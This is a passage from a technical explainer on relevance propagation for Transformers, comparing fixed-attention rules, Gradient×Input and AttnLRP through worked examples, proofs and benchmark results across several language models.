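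Unlike LSTM gates, attention weights must sum to 1, so deleting the second token gives all of its weight to the first. The output then rises from 1.25 to 2, so the second token's leave-one-out score is −0.75, three times its relevance. Deleting the first token leaves an output of −1, so its score is 2.25 instead of 1.5. The fixed-attention rule instead matches the effect of setting a token's value to zero without changing the weights.

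### What Gradient×Input adds up to

Ali and colleagues started from Gradient×Input and asked where in a Transformer it fails to conserve relevance. One such place is the attention head, where relevance can also flow through the match scores. Write $m_{ji}$ for the match score between positions $j$ and $i$, the number that goes into the softmax. Raising one score increases its token's weight at the expense of the others, so the output changes at the rate

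$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m_{ji}} = \alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - y_j).$$

Multiplying by $m_{ji}$ and summing over all positions gives the covariance between match scores and values, with the attention weights as probabilities. Each match score is a product of a query and a key, and Gradient×Input credits both factors in full, so the covariance counts twice. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that supply keys and values and $x'_j$ the tokens that supply queries. In the notation used here, the conservation equation of Ali and colleagues is

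$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(m_j, v)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

They state it for scores and tokens that average to zero, but the covariance terms come out the same without that assumption.

The last term is positive when the tokens that match the query best also raise the prediction most, and negative when they raise it least. It is zero if all the scores are equal or all the values are equal. Neither is likely in a trained head, since a token's score and value both depend on that token.

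In the example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 mean the match scores differ by about 1.10. The covariance is 0.75 · 0.25 · 1.10 · 3, or about 0.62, so Gradient×Input attributes a total of 1.25 + 2 · 0.62 = 2.49, nearly twice the output. If the values were 1 and 2 instead, the output would still be 1.25, but the covariance would be about −0.21 and the total 0.84. Some heads therefore count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

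### The rule for layer normalization

Gradient×Input fails more severely at layer normalization (LayerNorm), a step that Transformers use to keep activations at a stable scale. It subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \eta}}.$$

The small constant $\eta$ belongs to the network and has nothing to do with LRP's stabilizer. Ali and colleagues prove that Gradient×Input gives

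$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \eta}\right) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

When the variance is 1 and $\eta$ is $10^{-6}$, a typical setting, only about a millionth of the total relevance gets through. This has been called "relevance collapse".

The collapse happens because the sum of all Gradient×Input scores measures how the output responds when every input grows by the same percentage. LayerNorm removes such growth. The inputs 10, 20 and 30 give practically the same output as 1, 2 and 3, so the sum is almost zero. The individual scores can still be large, but they cancel each other out.

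Localization tests can miss this failure. *HiLRP* reports that when raw gradients were used in place of missing rules, relevance collapsed to exactly zero deep inside some image Transformers, yet the resulting maps still located objects well. A map that sums to zero still has a highest point, and a localization test checks only whether that point falls on the object.

The remedy is again to hold one factor constant, in this case $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \eta}$. What remains is a linear layer that subtracts the mean, and the usual rule applies:

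$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of values and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The constant factor appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels.

For example, the inputs 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3, so the third input lies 3 above the mean. The first input contributes −1/3 to this deviation, the second −2/3 and the third 4. If the third output has a relevance of 9, the inputs receive −1, −2 and 12, which sum to 9.

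This is the signal-take-all rule again. The deviation from the mean is the signal, and the scaling factor is a gate that depends on the same inputs but receives no relevance. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) reject holding attention weights constant but keep this treatment of normalization, which they also derive from deep Taylor decomposition.

Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two trained models, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits. For each example, they compared the output score with the sum of the input relevances. With both new rules, the sums were close to the scores, and the remaining gaps were probably due to biases. With Gradient×Input, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

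### Detaching the weights

These rules don't have to be programmed by hand, because neural network software computes gradients automatically and lets the user detach a value. The software uses a detached value as normal but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights in every head and the standard deviation in every LayerNorm, then run ordinary Gradient×Input.

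In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Arras and colleagues give a short proof that this reproduces the signal-take-all rule. Replace the product $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$ with

$$\hat z_j = [z_g]_{\text{detach}} \cdot z_s.$$

The value is unchanged, so $\hat z_j = z_j$, and so is the network's prediction. Gradient×Input defines the relevance of the product as $R_j = \hat z_j \cdot \partial f/\partial \hat z_j$. By the chain rule, with $z_g$ as a constant,

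$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_s} = z_g\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_g} = 0.$$

Multiplying each derivative by its own variable gives

$$R_s = z_s \cdot z_g \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat z_j} = \hat z_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat z_j} = R_j, \qquad R_g = 0.$$

Detaching removes exactly the surplus that Gradient×Input would otherwise credit to the gate.

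The trick needs no stabilizer, because Gradient×Input never divides by an activation. It is also fast, because the software can skip computing gradients through detached values. On short film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured an average of 0.012 seconds per explanation with both rules, compared with 0.017 for plain Gradient×Input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient is that of a modified network, which gives the same output as the original for this input but whose attention pattern would stay the same if the input changed. If the model consisted only of attention and normalization layers, the modified network would be linear in the token vectors. Each token's relevance would then be its exact contribution to the output, apart from biases.

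Transformers also have feed-forward layers with curved activation functions. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, used plain gradients there instead of LRP's rule for activation functions. With gradients, an input of 1 to GELU, a common activation function in Transformers, receives about 129% of the output's relevance instead of 100%.

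Detaching solves this too. For an activation function $g(z)$, Arras and colleagues write the output as

$$\hat z = z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{detach}}.$$

GELU is itself a product, $z \cdot \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate on $z$, and LRP's usual rule assigns it no relevance.

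The detached version works on models that someone else has trained. Ali and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT, a small language model, in a version trained to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. They found no consistent difference in relevance between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" could push the judgment furthest toward positive, while the names with the strongest negative relevance included "chan" and "castro". Because the attention weights were held constant, these scores measure what the names contributed through their value vectors, not how they redirected attention.

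### Earlier versions of LRP for Transformers

Researchers had applied LRP to Transformers before 2022, but without holding the attention weights fixed. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to find which heads matter in a translation model. It adopted the rules that Ding and co-workers had used for recurrent translation models, including the proportional rule for products. LRP ranked a few heads in each layer far above the rest. A separate experiment that removed heads step by step supported the ranking, since the heads with a recognizable function were removed last.

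The study stopped the backward pass at the attention heads, so it produced no relevance for individual words. It also rescaled the heads' relevances within each layer, which hides any error in the total.

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) later did trace predictions back to the words. They measured how much each translated word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words the model has already produced. They found, for example, that the source's share falls as the translation gets longer. They chose LRP for its conservation property because they wanted shares of a total, not just a ranking.

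They used a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. For the softmax, they divided relevance using a first-order approximation and split the approximation's constant term equally among the inputs. They treated the other steps inside attention as linear, although the product of attention weights and values is linear only if one of the two is held constant.

Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubles the total relevance, as Gradient×Input does at a product, whether the rule counts all contributions or only positive ones. Rescaling the final relevances restores the total but may not restore the shares, because some relevance takes the skip connections, which carry a token's vector around the attention layer, and isn't doubled there. The shares of source and translation could therefore be wrong if their relevance passed through different numbers of attention products.

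Chefer and colleagues were aware of the doubling and rescaled at each product instead. With $R_A$ and $R_V$ as the total relevances of the attention weights and the values before rescaling, the attention weights receive the fraction

$$\frac{|R_A|}{|R_A| + |R_V|}$$

of the relevance that entered, and the values receive the rest. Since both totals equal the full relevance before rescaling, each side ends up with half, as under the equal-split rule.

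They needed the same rescaling at skip connections, where conservation holds but the relevances can become enormous when the two branches nearly cancel.

Their final explanation multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, averages over heads, keeps only the positive part, and combines the results across layers. The scores therefore come from the gates (the attention weights) rather than directly from the values, which is the reverse of the signal-take-all rule. They no longer add up to the prediction.

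The softmax caused more trouble in practice than the doubling. Achtibat and colleagues compared four ways of handling it on a question about a 1922 Mount Everest expedition. Relevances stayed between −4 and 4 both with the attention weights held constant and with AttnLRP's own rule. Passing relevance through the softmax unchanged or sharing the constant term equally produced values of up to $10^{15}$ in either direction, and heatmaps that looked like random noise.

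The explosion occurs because a softmax turns a match score of zero into a positive weight, so a score near zero can receive a lot of relevance. That score is a sum of query-key products that nearly cancel, so the epsilon rule without a stabilizer splits its relevance into very large positive and negative shares. Repeating this over many layers produces enormous values. The fixed-attention rule avoids the problem because it never sends relevance into the softmax.

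### What a lookup leaves uncredited

The drawback of this stability is clearest in a task where the main difficulty is choosing which tokens to attend to. In the prompt "a:3, b:7, b:?", for example, the model has to replace the question mark with the digit that belongs to "b".

A Transformer can solve this in two steps. An early head copies each label onto the digit that follows it, so the position of "7" also carries the label "b". A later head at the question mark forms a query for "b". The query matches the key at "7", and the head copies that digit's value to the output.

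Suppose the later head gives "7" a weight of 0.98 and "3" a weight of 0.02, and we want to explain the score of "7" minus the score of "3". Before weighting, the value vector of "7" adds 5 to this difference and that of "3" subtracts 5, so the head contributes 0.98 · 5 − 0.02 · 5 = 4.8. For simplicity, we assume that the value vectors contain only the digits, not the labels, and that an unmatched query gives both digits equal weight.

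| Token | Relevance through this head | Replacement | Drop in the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 4.9 | "8" | 4.9 |
| "3" | −0.1 | "8" | −0.1 |
| First "b" | 0 | "c" | 4.8 |
| Final "b" | 0 | "a" | 9.6 |

The relevance of the two digits exactly equals the effect of replacing them. Both occurrences of "b" receive zero relevance, although the final "b" determines the answer. If it were "a", the head would retrieve the 3 and the difference would be −4.8. As with the moneybag in the LSTM, the explanation shows which digit the head copied but not why.

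A trained model would rarely separate the two kinds of information so neatly. If the value vector at "7" also carried some of the label, the first "b" could receive relevance through it. The final "b" could receive some through other heads or skip connections, but none of that relevance would measure its part in the lookup.

Plain Gradient×Input wouldn't measure the query's influence well either. The softmax is nearly flat when one weight is 0.98, so the query would receive only about 0.76, even though changing it moves the score difference by 9.6.

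The same gap affects information about word order. Transformers need a positional encoding to mark each token's place in the text. Ali and colleagues worked with models that add the encoding to the token's vector at the start, so a token's relevance includes that of its position. Many newer language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. The encoding then acts only through the attention weights, so it receives no relevance under the fixed-attention rule. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP methods for Transformers have overlooked positional encoding and therefore violate conservation.

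Achtibat and colleagues object that the rule also prevents researchers from studying the inside of the attention mechanism. It assigns zero relevance to every neuron in the query and key vectors for every prompt, however much the model relies on them. In an LSTM, a second LRP pass can start at a gate and show what opened it, but a second pass from a match score immediately reaches the product of a query and a key, neither of which is clearly the gate.

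## What happens if attention weights receive a share instead?

AttnLRP sends relevance into an attention head through both the values and the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues designed it because they think holding the weights fixed avoids the softmax without explaining it. AttnLRP is also meant to explain the attention pattern. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that fixed-attention methods take this pattern as given.

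Achtibat and colleagues also want relevance scores for neurons inside the network. In a small language model, Phi-1.5, they used AttnLRP to find one neuron associated with cold and another with sweets. When they switched off the cold neuron and amplified the sweets neuron, the model placed ice bears in "the candy store". This shows that relevance scores for internal neurons can be useful, but it is weak evidence that queries and keys need a share, because both neurons were in feed-forward layers, which also receive relevance when attention weights are treated as fixed.

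### Half for the weight and half for the value

AttnLRP starts with the same step as the fixed-attention rule. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of a head's output $y_{jp}$ among the terms $\alpha_{ji} v_{ip}$ in proportion to their size. AttnLRP then splits each term's relevance equally between its two factors. Without the stabilizer, the result is

$$R(\alpha_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{\alpha_{ji}\, v_{ip}}{2\,y_{jp}}\,R(y_{jp}), \qquad R(v_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{\alpha_{ji}\, v_{ip}}{2\,y_{jp}}\,R(y_{jp}).$$

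Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split for a product of any number of factors, $f = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_N$, in two ways. One is a Taylor expansion at the actual input. The derivative with respect to one factor is the product of all the others, so each first-order term equals $f$. The $N$ terms add up to $Nf$, and a constant of $-(N-1)f$ corrects the total. Spreading this constant evenly over the factors gives each one $f/N$. Dropping the constant and rescaling gives the same shares.

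The derivation of the signal-take-all rule instead used the nearest zero of the product as its reference point, so deep Taylor decomposition can support either rule, depending on which point is chosen.

The other derivation uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It starts from a baseline, switches the factors on one at a time, and averages each factor's gain over all possible orders. With a baseline of zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is switched on, so that factor gets the whole gain. Each factor comes last equally often, so they all receive the same share.

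But an attention weight is never zero, and a different baseline changes how much credit the weight receives. Suppose a weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 2, which gives 1.5. With two tokens, a natural baseline is equal attention, a weight of 0.5, and a value of 0. If we change the value from 0 to 2 first, it adds 1 and the weight then adds 0.5. In the other order, the weight adds nothing and the value adds 1.5. The averages are 0.25 for the weight and 1.25 for the value. If the baseline is the observed weight of 0.75, the value receives all 1.5, as under the signal-take-all rule. Much of the difference between the two rules comes from the choice of baseline weight.

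The equal split is as easy to program as fixed attention. Arras and colleagues replace a product $z_a \cdot z_b$ with

$$\hat z = \tfrac12\, z_a z_b + \left[\tfrac12\, z_a z_b\right]_{\text{detach}}.$$

The value stays the same, but only half of it carries a gradient. Gradient×Input then gives each factor $R/2$ instead of $R$.

### From the weights to the queries and keys

The attention weights now hold relevance, which has to go back through the softmax to the match scores. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by its slopes at the actual scores. For a single query with match scores $m_i$ and attention weights $\alpha_i$, the slopes are

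$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial m_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial m_i} = -\alpha_k\,\alpha_i \quad (k \neq i).$$

Each weight $\alpha_k$ passes the fraction $\frac{m_i}{\alpha_k}\frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial m_i}$ of its relevance to the score $m_i$. Adding up these contributions gives

$$R(m_i) = m_i\Big(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big).$$

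The bracket compares a weight's relevance with what it would be if relevance were proportional to attention. A positive score therefore receives positive relevance if its token contributed more than expected from its attention weight alone. Arras and colleagues prove that this rule is the same as Gradient×Input for the softmax.

Each match score is a sum of products of query and key entries. AttnLRP handles the score the same way as the head's output. It first divides the relevance among the products, then splits each share equally between the query and the key. This avoids deciding which of the two is the gate.

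In the two-token example from the previous section, the attention weights were 0.75 and 0.25, the values 2 and −1, and the output 1.25. Match scores of ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0 produce these weights. The two terms of the output hold relevances of 1.5 and −0.25, so the values receive 0.75 and −0.125, and the attention weights receive the same amounts. The weights' total is 0.625, and the softmax rule gives

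$$R(m_1) = 1.10\,(0.75 - 0.75 \cdot 0.625) \approx 0.31, \qquad R(m_2) = 0.$$

The query and the first key each take half of the 0.31.

| Recipient | Fixed-attention rule | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First token's value | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Second token's value | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| First token's key | 0 | 0.15 |
| Second token's key | 0 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 0.15 |
| Absorbed at the softmax | 0 | 0.32 |

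The 0.31 is half the covariance between match scores and values, whereas Gradient×Input counts the full covariance. AttnLRP adds nothing to the total, but about a quarter of the original 1.25 never reaches a token.

### Does the softmax have a bias?

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. Even if all $N$ match scores are zero, every attention weight is $1/N$. They argue that the inputs can't have caused this default, so the softmax should absorb part of the relevance, as a linear layer's bias does. Arras and colleagues accept this justification. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Returning the constant term to the inputs made relevances explode in the Mount Everest example, and Achtibat and colleagues warn that dropping it and rescaling the rest can flip signs.

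The two-token example supports the comparison fairly well. If both scores were zero, each weight would be 0.5 and the output would be 0.5. The attention weights would receive half of that output, so the bias should absorb about 0.25. It absorbs 0.32, and the difference of 0.07 is the error of the linear approximation.

The comparison works much less well when attention is sharp. In the lookup prompt "a:3, b:7, b:?", the head gave "7" a weight of 0.98 and contributed 4.8 to the score difference. With equal attention, the two digits would cancel and the head would contribute nothing, so a bias should absorb nothing. AttnLRP assigns 2.4 to the attention weights. If the unmatched score is 0, the matched score is 3.89, and only 0.38 passes through the softmax. The other 2.02 is lost, and all of that loss is approximation error.

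Half of that 0.38 goes to the query, so the final "b" receives 0.19 through this head. The first "b" can receive at most 0.19 through the key. AttnLRP credits both tokens that the fixed-attention rule missed, but the amounts are far too small to reflect their role in the lookup.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a saturated softmax passes on almost no relevance, but point out that the values in an attention head still receive their half. For a very sharp head, the resulting explanation is nearly the fixed-attention explanation divided by two. The halving matters because the skip connection around the head keeps all of its relevance. If the head and the skip connection each contribute 5 to a position, the skip connection passes on 5 and the values only 2.5. Relevance that passes through several sharp heads is halved each time, much as it was at the forget gates of an LSTM under the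 equal-split rule.

In an ablation on image Transformers, *HiLRP* found that only 29% of the relevance was conserved under AttnLRP's softmax rule, compared with 82% when attention was held fixed. It therefore treats the AttnLRP map as a sharpened picture of what matters rather than a division of the prediction score.

### When attention is flat

You et al. raise a different objection to the softmax rule. When several match scores are large but similar, softmax spreads attention evenly among them, and the slopes at that point are little help in predicting what would happen if one input were removed.

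If both tokens in the example have the same match score, each weight is 0.5 and the output is 0.5, whatever the score. The table shows the size of the problem by comparing the first key's relevance with the drop in the output when that key is set to zero.

| Match score of both tokens | Relevance of the first key | Drop in output without the first key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
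| 50 | 9.38 | 1.50 |

The relevance grows in proportion to the score, while the actual effect levels off at 1.5. The second key receives the negative of this relevance, so the two sum to zero and checking the sum does not reveal the mismatch.

The score that both tokens share has no effect on the prediction, because adding the same number to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. A bias in the layer that computes the keys shifts all the match scores of a given query by the same amount. Two Transformers that differ only in this bias therefore always make the same predictions, but AttnLRP can explain them differently. The bias doesn't affect the fixed-attention rule, because that rule depends only on the attention weights and the values.

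You et al. also argue that when attention is uniform by default, LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even if none of them matters. This criticism fits the older rules that share out the constant term better than it fits AttnLRP, which passes no relevance to a match score of zero.

### How the order of multiplication changes the shares

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same explanation. Researchers had already shown that LRP violates this requirement for some arrangements of rectifiers and normalization layers. You et al. prove that AttnLRP's equal split violates it for products too.

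Their example is 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the last step multiplies 6 by 4, so the equal split gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the 6, which passes 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and the 4 receive 6 each.

| Computation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
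| One product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row follows from Achtibat and colleagues' formula, which gives each of three factors a third. The equal split is therefore consistent only if the explanation method identifies the whole product before splitting anything. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, also gives 8 to each factor, however the factors are grouped, because it uses only the function's derivatives.

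Software usually doesn't treat a product of several factors as a single operation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) attaches a relevance rule to each elementary operation a program performs, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication. Rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 architectures, without model-specific code. But if such a tool splits relevance equally at every multiplication, its explanations depend on the order of the multiplications in the code.

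The order of multiplication is a choice in linear attention, a form of attention that leaves out the softmax. In its simplest version, the output is the product of the query, key and value matrices, $QK^\top V$. Computing $(QK^\top)V$ first produces a match score for every pair of tokens. Computing $Q(K^\top V)$ first combines the keys and values into a small matrix, which is then multiplied by each query. This is faster for long texts. Both orders give the same output, but under the equal split the values receive half of the relevance in the first order and a quarter in the second, while the queries receive a quarter in the first and half in the second.

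You et al. built both versions with the same weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits, and AttnLRP's explanations of the two differed (correlation 0.79). Ordinary attention can't be regrouped this way because the softmax sits between the two multiplications. You et al. only suspect that a similar problem occurs there, but the key bias in the flat-attention example shows that AttnLRP can violate implementation invariance in ordinary attention too.

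As a remedy, You et al. suggest explaining larger attention blocks as single units. Researchers already do something similar for image networks when they merge a normalization layer into the layer before it. You et al. have not worked out such a rule for attention.

### Can the signal-take-all rule avoid this?

The signal-take-all rule gives the same answer for both groupings if the same factor is always the signal. For example, if the 4 in 2 · 3 · 4 is the signal, it receives all 24 under both groupings. In $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$, the bracket counts as the signal in the outer multiplication because it contains the 4, and the 4 is the signal inside the bracket.

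The same holds for linear attention. If the query is 1, the keys are 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are 2 and −1, the output is again 1.25.

| Rule | Order of multiplication | Query | Both keys | Both values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-split | $(QK^\top)V$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Equal-split | $Q(K^\top V)$ | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Signal-take-all, values as signal | either | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Signal-take-all, query as signal | either | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

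If we detach the queries and keys, the relevance of the values is their Gradient×Input score with everything else held constant. The order of multiplication can't change this score, because a derivative depends only on the function.

However, as in the "very good" example, the explanation depends entirely on the choice of signal. Treating the values as the signal shows which tokens supplied the content of the output, while treating the query as the signal gives all the credit to the token the query was computed from.

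The order of multiplication can also influence which factor seems like the natural signal. In $(QK^\top)V$, the first multiplication produces something like a table of attention weights, so it seems reasonable to hold that table fixed and credit the values. In $Q(K^\top V)$, the first multiplication produces a matrix that acts on the query much as trained weights would, so the query looks like the signal. An analyst who always holds the first result fixed would credit the values in one program and the query in the other, which violates implementation invariance more severely than the equal split does.

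The general definition in *HiLRP* covers linear attention, but it requires only that one factor act as a fixed gate and doesn't specify which one. Without a softmax, the activation function can't identify the gate either. The analyst has to designate the queries, keys or values as the signal before looking at how the program multiplies them.

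## Which treatment of attention gives the more accurate explanations?

No test has settled this question. AttnLRP scored higher in most experiments that deleted parts of the input, while fixed attention agreed better with leave-one-out scores on short film reviews. In a test of grammar, the better rule depended on the family of language model. Other choices, such as the rule for normalization, sometimes mattered more than the treatment of attention.

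### Most of the early gain came from normalization

Ali and colleagues compared fixed attention with Gradient×Input in 2022, two years before AttnLRP appeared. They tested the attention rule and the normalization rule separately and then together, on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. They calculated an activation score by restoring the inputs in order of relevance and averaging the probability of the correct class. The score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

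| Explanation | Short reviews (SST-2) | Long reviews (IMDB) | Average of all nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.535 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.728 |
| Fixed attention only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.737 |
| Normalization rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.777 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.783 |

The two rules together raised the average by 0.055, and the normalization rule alone raised it by 0.049. Fixed attention alone lowered the score on the long reviews and, very slightly, on the molecules. Adding it to the normalization rule improved the score on all nine datasets, but only by 0.006 on average.

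This fits the conservation analysis, in which Gradient×Input failed far more severely at LayerNorm than in the attention heads.

Fixed attention did better on the pruning test, in which Ali and colleagues removed the words with the smallest absolute relevance first and measured the squared change in the model's output, so lower is better. On the long reviews, fixed attention alone reduced this error from 0.87 to 0.77, although it had made the activation score worse on the same dataset. On the short reviews, the normalization rule alone reduced the error from 2.10 to 1.78, and adding fixed attention reduced it further to 1.56, a good part of the total improvement. But fixed attention alone increased the error on three of the nine datasets.

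The activation score depends heavily on which words have the largest positive relevance, while pruning starts with words whose relevance is near zero, whether positive or negative. A rule can therefore identify unimportant words better without ordering the important ones better.

Treating the attention weights as fixed usually gave more accurate explanations than crediting both factors of a product in full, but these results don't show whether giving the weights a share of the credit would be better.

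### Deleting words from larger models

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two treatments in 2024. They tested LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by replacing the vectors of the input tokens with zeros, first from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. If the relevance scores are accurate, the model's output score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. They measured the area between the two curves, which is about zero for a random order. They used 4,000 samples for each of two tasks, judging film reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

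Another test used questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. An explanation succeeds if the token it marks as most relevant is part of the answer. The test used Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7b, and included only questions the model answered correctly.

AttnLRP scored higher on every task. But LLaMA 2 and Mixtral also multiply values outside their attention heads. Both have gated feed-forward layers, in which one branch scales another. Mixtral also has routing layers, which use softmax weights to combine the outputs of several smaller networks called experts. Achtibat and colleagues extended the fixed-attention approach to these products by analogy, holding the scaling factor constant. They then replaced these rules with AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time.

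| Layers that use AttnLRP's rules | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, next word | Mixtral, answer found | Flan-T5, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 90% |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% | 94% |
| Attention and gated feed-forward | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% | – |
| Attention, gated feed-forward and routing | – | – | 96% | – |

Attention accounts for about half of the gain on LLaMA 2 and for 20 of the 46 percentage points on Mixtral. These shares could change if the layers were switched in a different order. On Flan-T5, which has neither of the other two products, the difference was only 4 points.

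The full gap between the methods therefore exaggerates the effect of the attention rule. It is still evidence against the signal-take-all rule more broadly, because the baseline used that rule for the other products too. However, the feed-forward result depends on which branch one treats as the gate. The branch held constant here is the output of SiLU, an activation function with no upper limit, so it is less like an LSTM gate than an attention weight is.

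Another comparison in the same study suggests that the attention weights contain useful information in these models. A method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines them across layers found the answer in 91% of cases on Mixtral and scored 9.79 on next-word prediction. Both results are better than the fixed-attention baseline's, although the method can't assign negative relevance.

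The question-answering test assumes that the model relies only on the answer itself. For the question "In what country is Normandy located?", fixed attention gave the most relevance to "Normandy" in the passage, while AttnLRP gave the most to "France". The first explanation fails the test, even though a model plausibly has to find "Normandy" to find its country. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption isn't entirely accurate but consider it good enough to show a trend.

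Some of the other differences are harder to justify as differences in interpretation. In the Mount Everest example, fixed attention put a lot of relevance on the start-of-text marker and some on unrelated words such as "attracts". AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the correct number.

### Finding the subject in six language models

In 2025, Arras and colleagues tested both methods on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two forms' scores, then checked whether the verb's subject received the most relevance. A grammar parser identified the subjects, and they counted only sentences where the model predicted the correct form.

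Wrong labels can distort the scores in such a test. An earlier benchmark always labelled the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit, another method that holds attention weights fixed, scored about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence gets 1 if the subject has the highest relevance, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. If the subject has several tokens, the highest-ranked one counts.

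| Model | Fixed attention | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.718 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

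AttnLRP did better on BERT and much better on Llama, while fixed attention did better on GPT-2. The pattern is the same for the smaller and larger model in each family. It also holds in all six models on two other measures: how often the subject is among the two most relevant tokens, and how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject.

ALTI-Logit and the other method that holds attention fixed both beat AttnLRP on GPT-2 and both lose to it on Llama, which makes an accident of implementation less likely. Two of AttnLRP's developers, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, co-wrote this comparison, so the GPT-2 result does not come from a rival group.

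On BERT-base, the size of the gradient did slightly better than either LRP method. It has no rule for products and doesn't divide the prediction into shares, so a method can find the subject without solving the problem these rules address.

A fourth measure counted a token as correct if it was inside the subject and had positive relevance, or outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. Fixed attention and AttnLRP scored between 0.23 and 0.45, worse than the 0.50 of random relevances. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure is wrong to assume that only words in the subject should have positive relevance, because other words can also support the correct verb form.

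### Why does GPT-2 behave differently?

Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, because most components of the models are similar. Llama's gated feed-forward layers may widen its gap, as they did for LLaMA 2, but they don't explain the reversal, because BERT and GPT-2 both have ordinary feed-forward layers and give opposite results. Reading direction doesn't explain it either, because GPT-2 and Llama both read from left to right while BERT sees the whole sentence.

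One difference that does match is that the standard software for BERT and Llama adds a marker at the start of the text, while GPT-2's doesn't by default. Fixed attention gave such a marker a lot of relevance in the Mount Everest example, and ALTI-Logit did the same in examples from Llama-3.2-1B. If the marker ranks first in relevance, the subject can't rank higher than second.

The published scores allow a rough check. On Llama-3.2-1B, fixed attention placed the subject among the top two tokens in 69% of sentences. Let $a$ be the fraction in which it came first. The sentences with the subject in first or second place then contribute $a + (0.69 - a)/2$ to the mean reciprocal rank. This can't exceed the total of 0.533, so

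$$0.345 + \frac{a}{2} \le 0.533, \qquad a \le 0.38.$$

The subject therefore ranked first in at most 38% of sentences and second in at least 31%. With AttnLRP, it ranked first in at least 67%, by the same kind of calculation.

Under fixed attention, another token often outranked the subject, as expected if the marker were responsible. But on BERT-base the subject came second in at most 31% of sentences, so the marker could account for fewer sentences there. Removing the markers from the ranking would test this directly.

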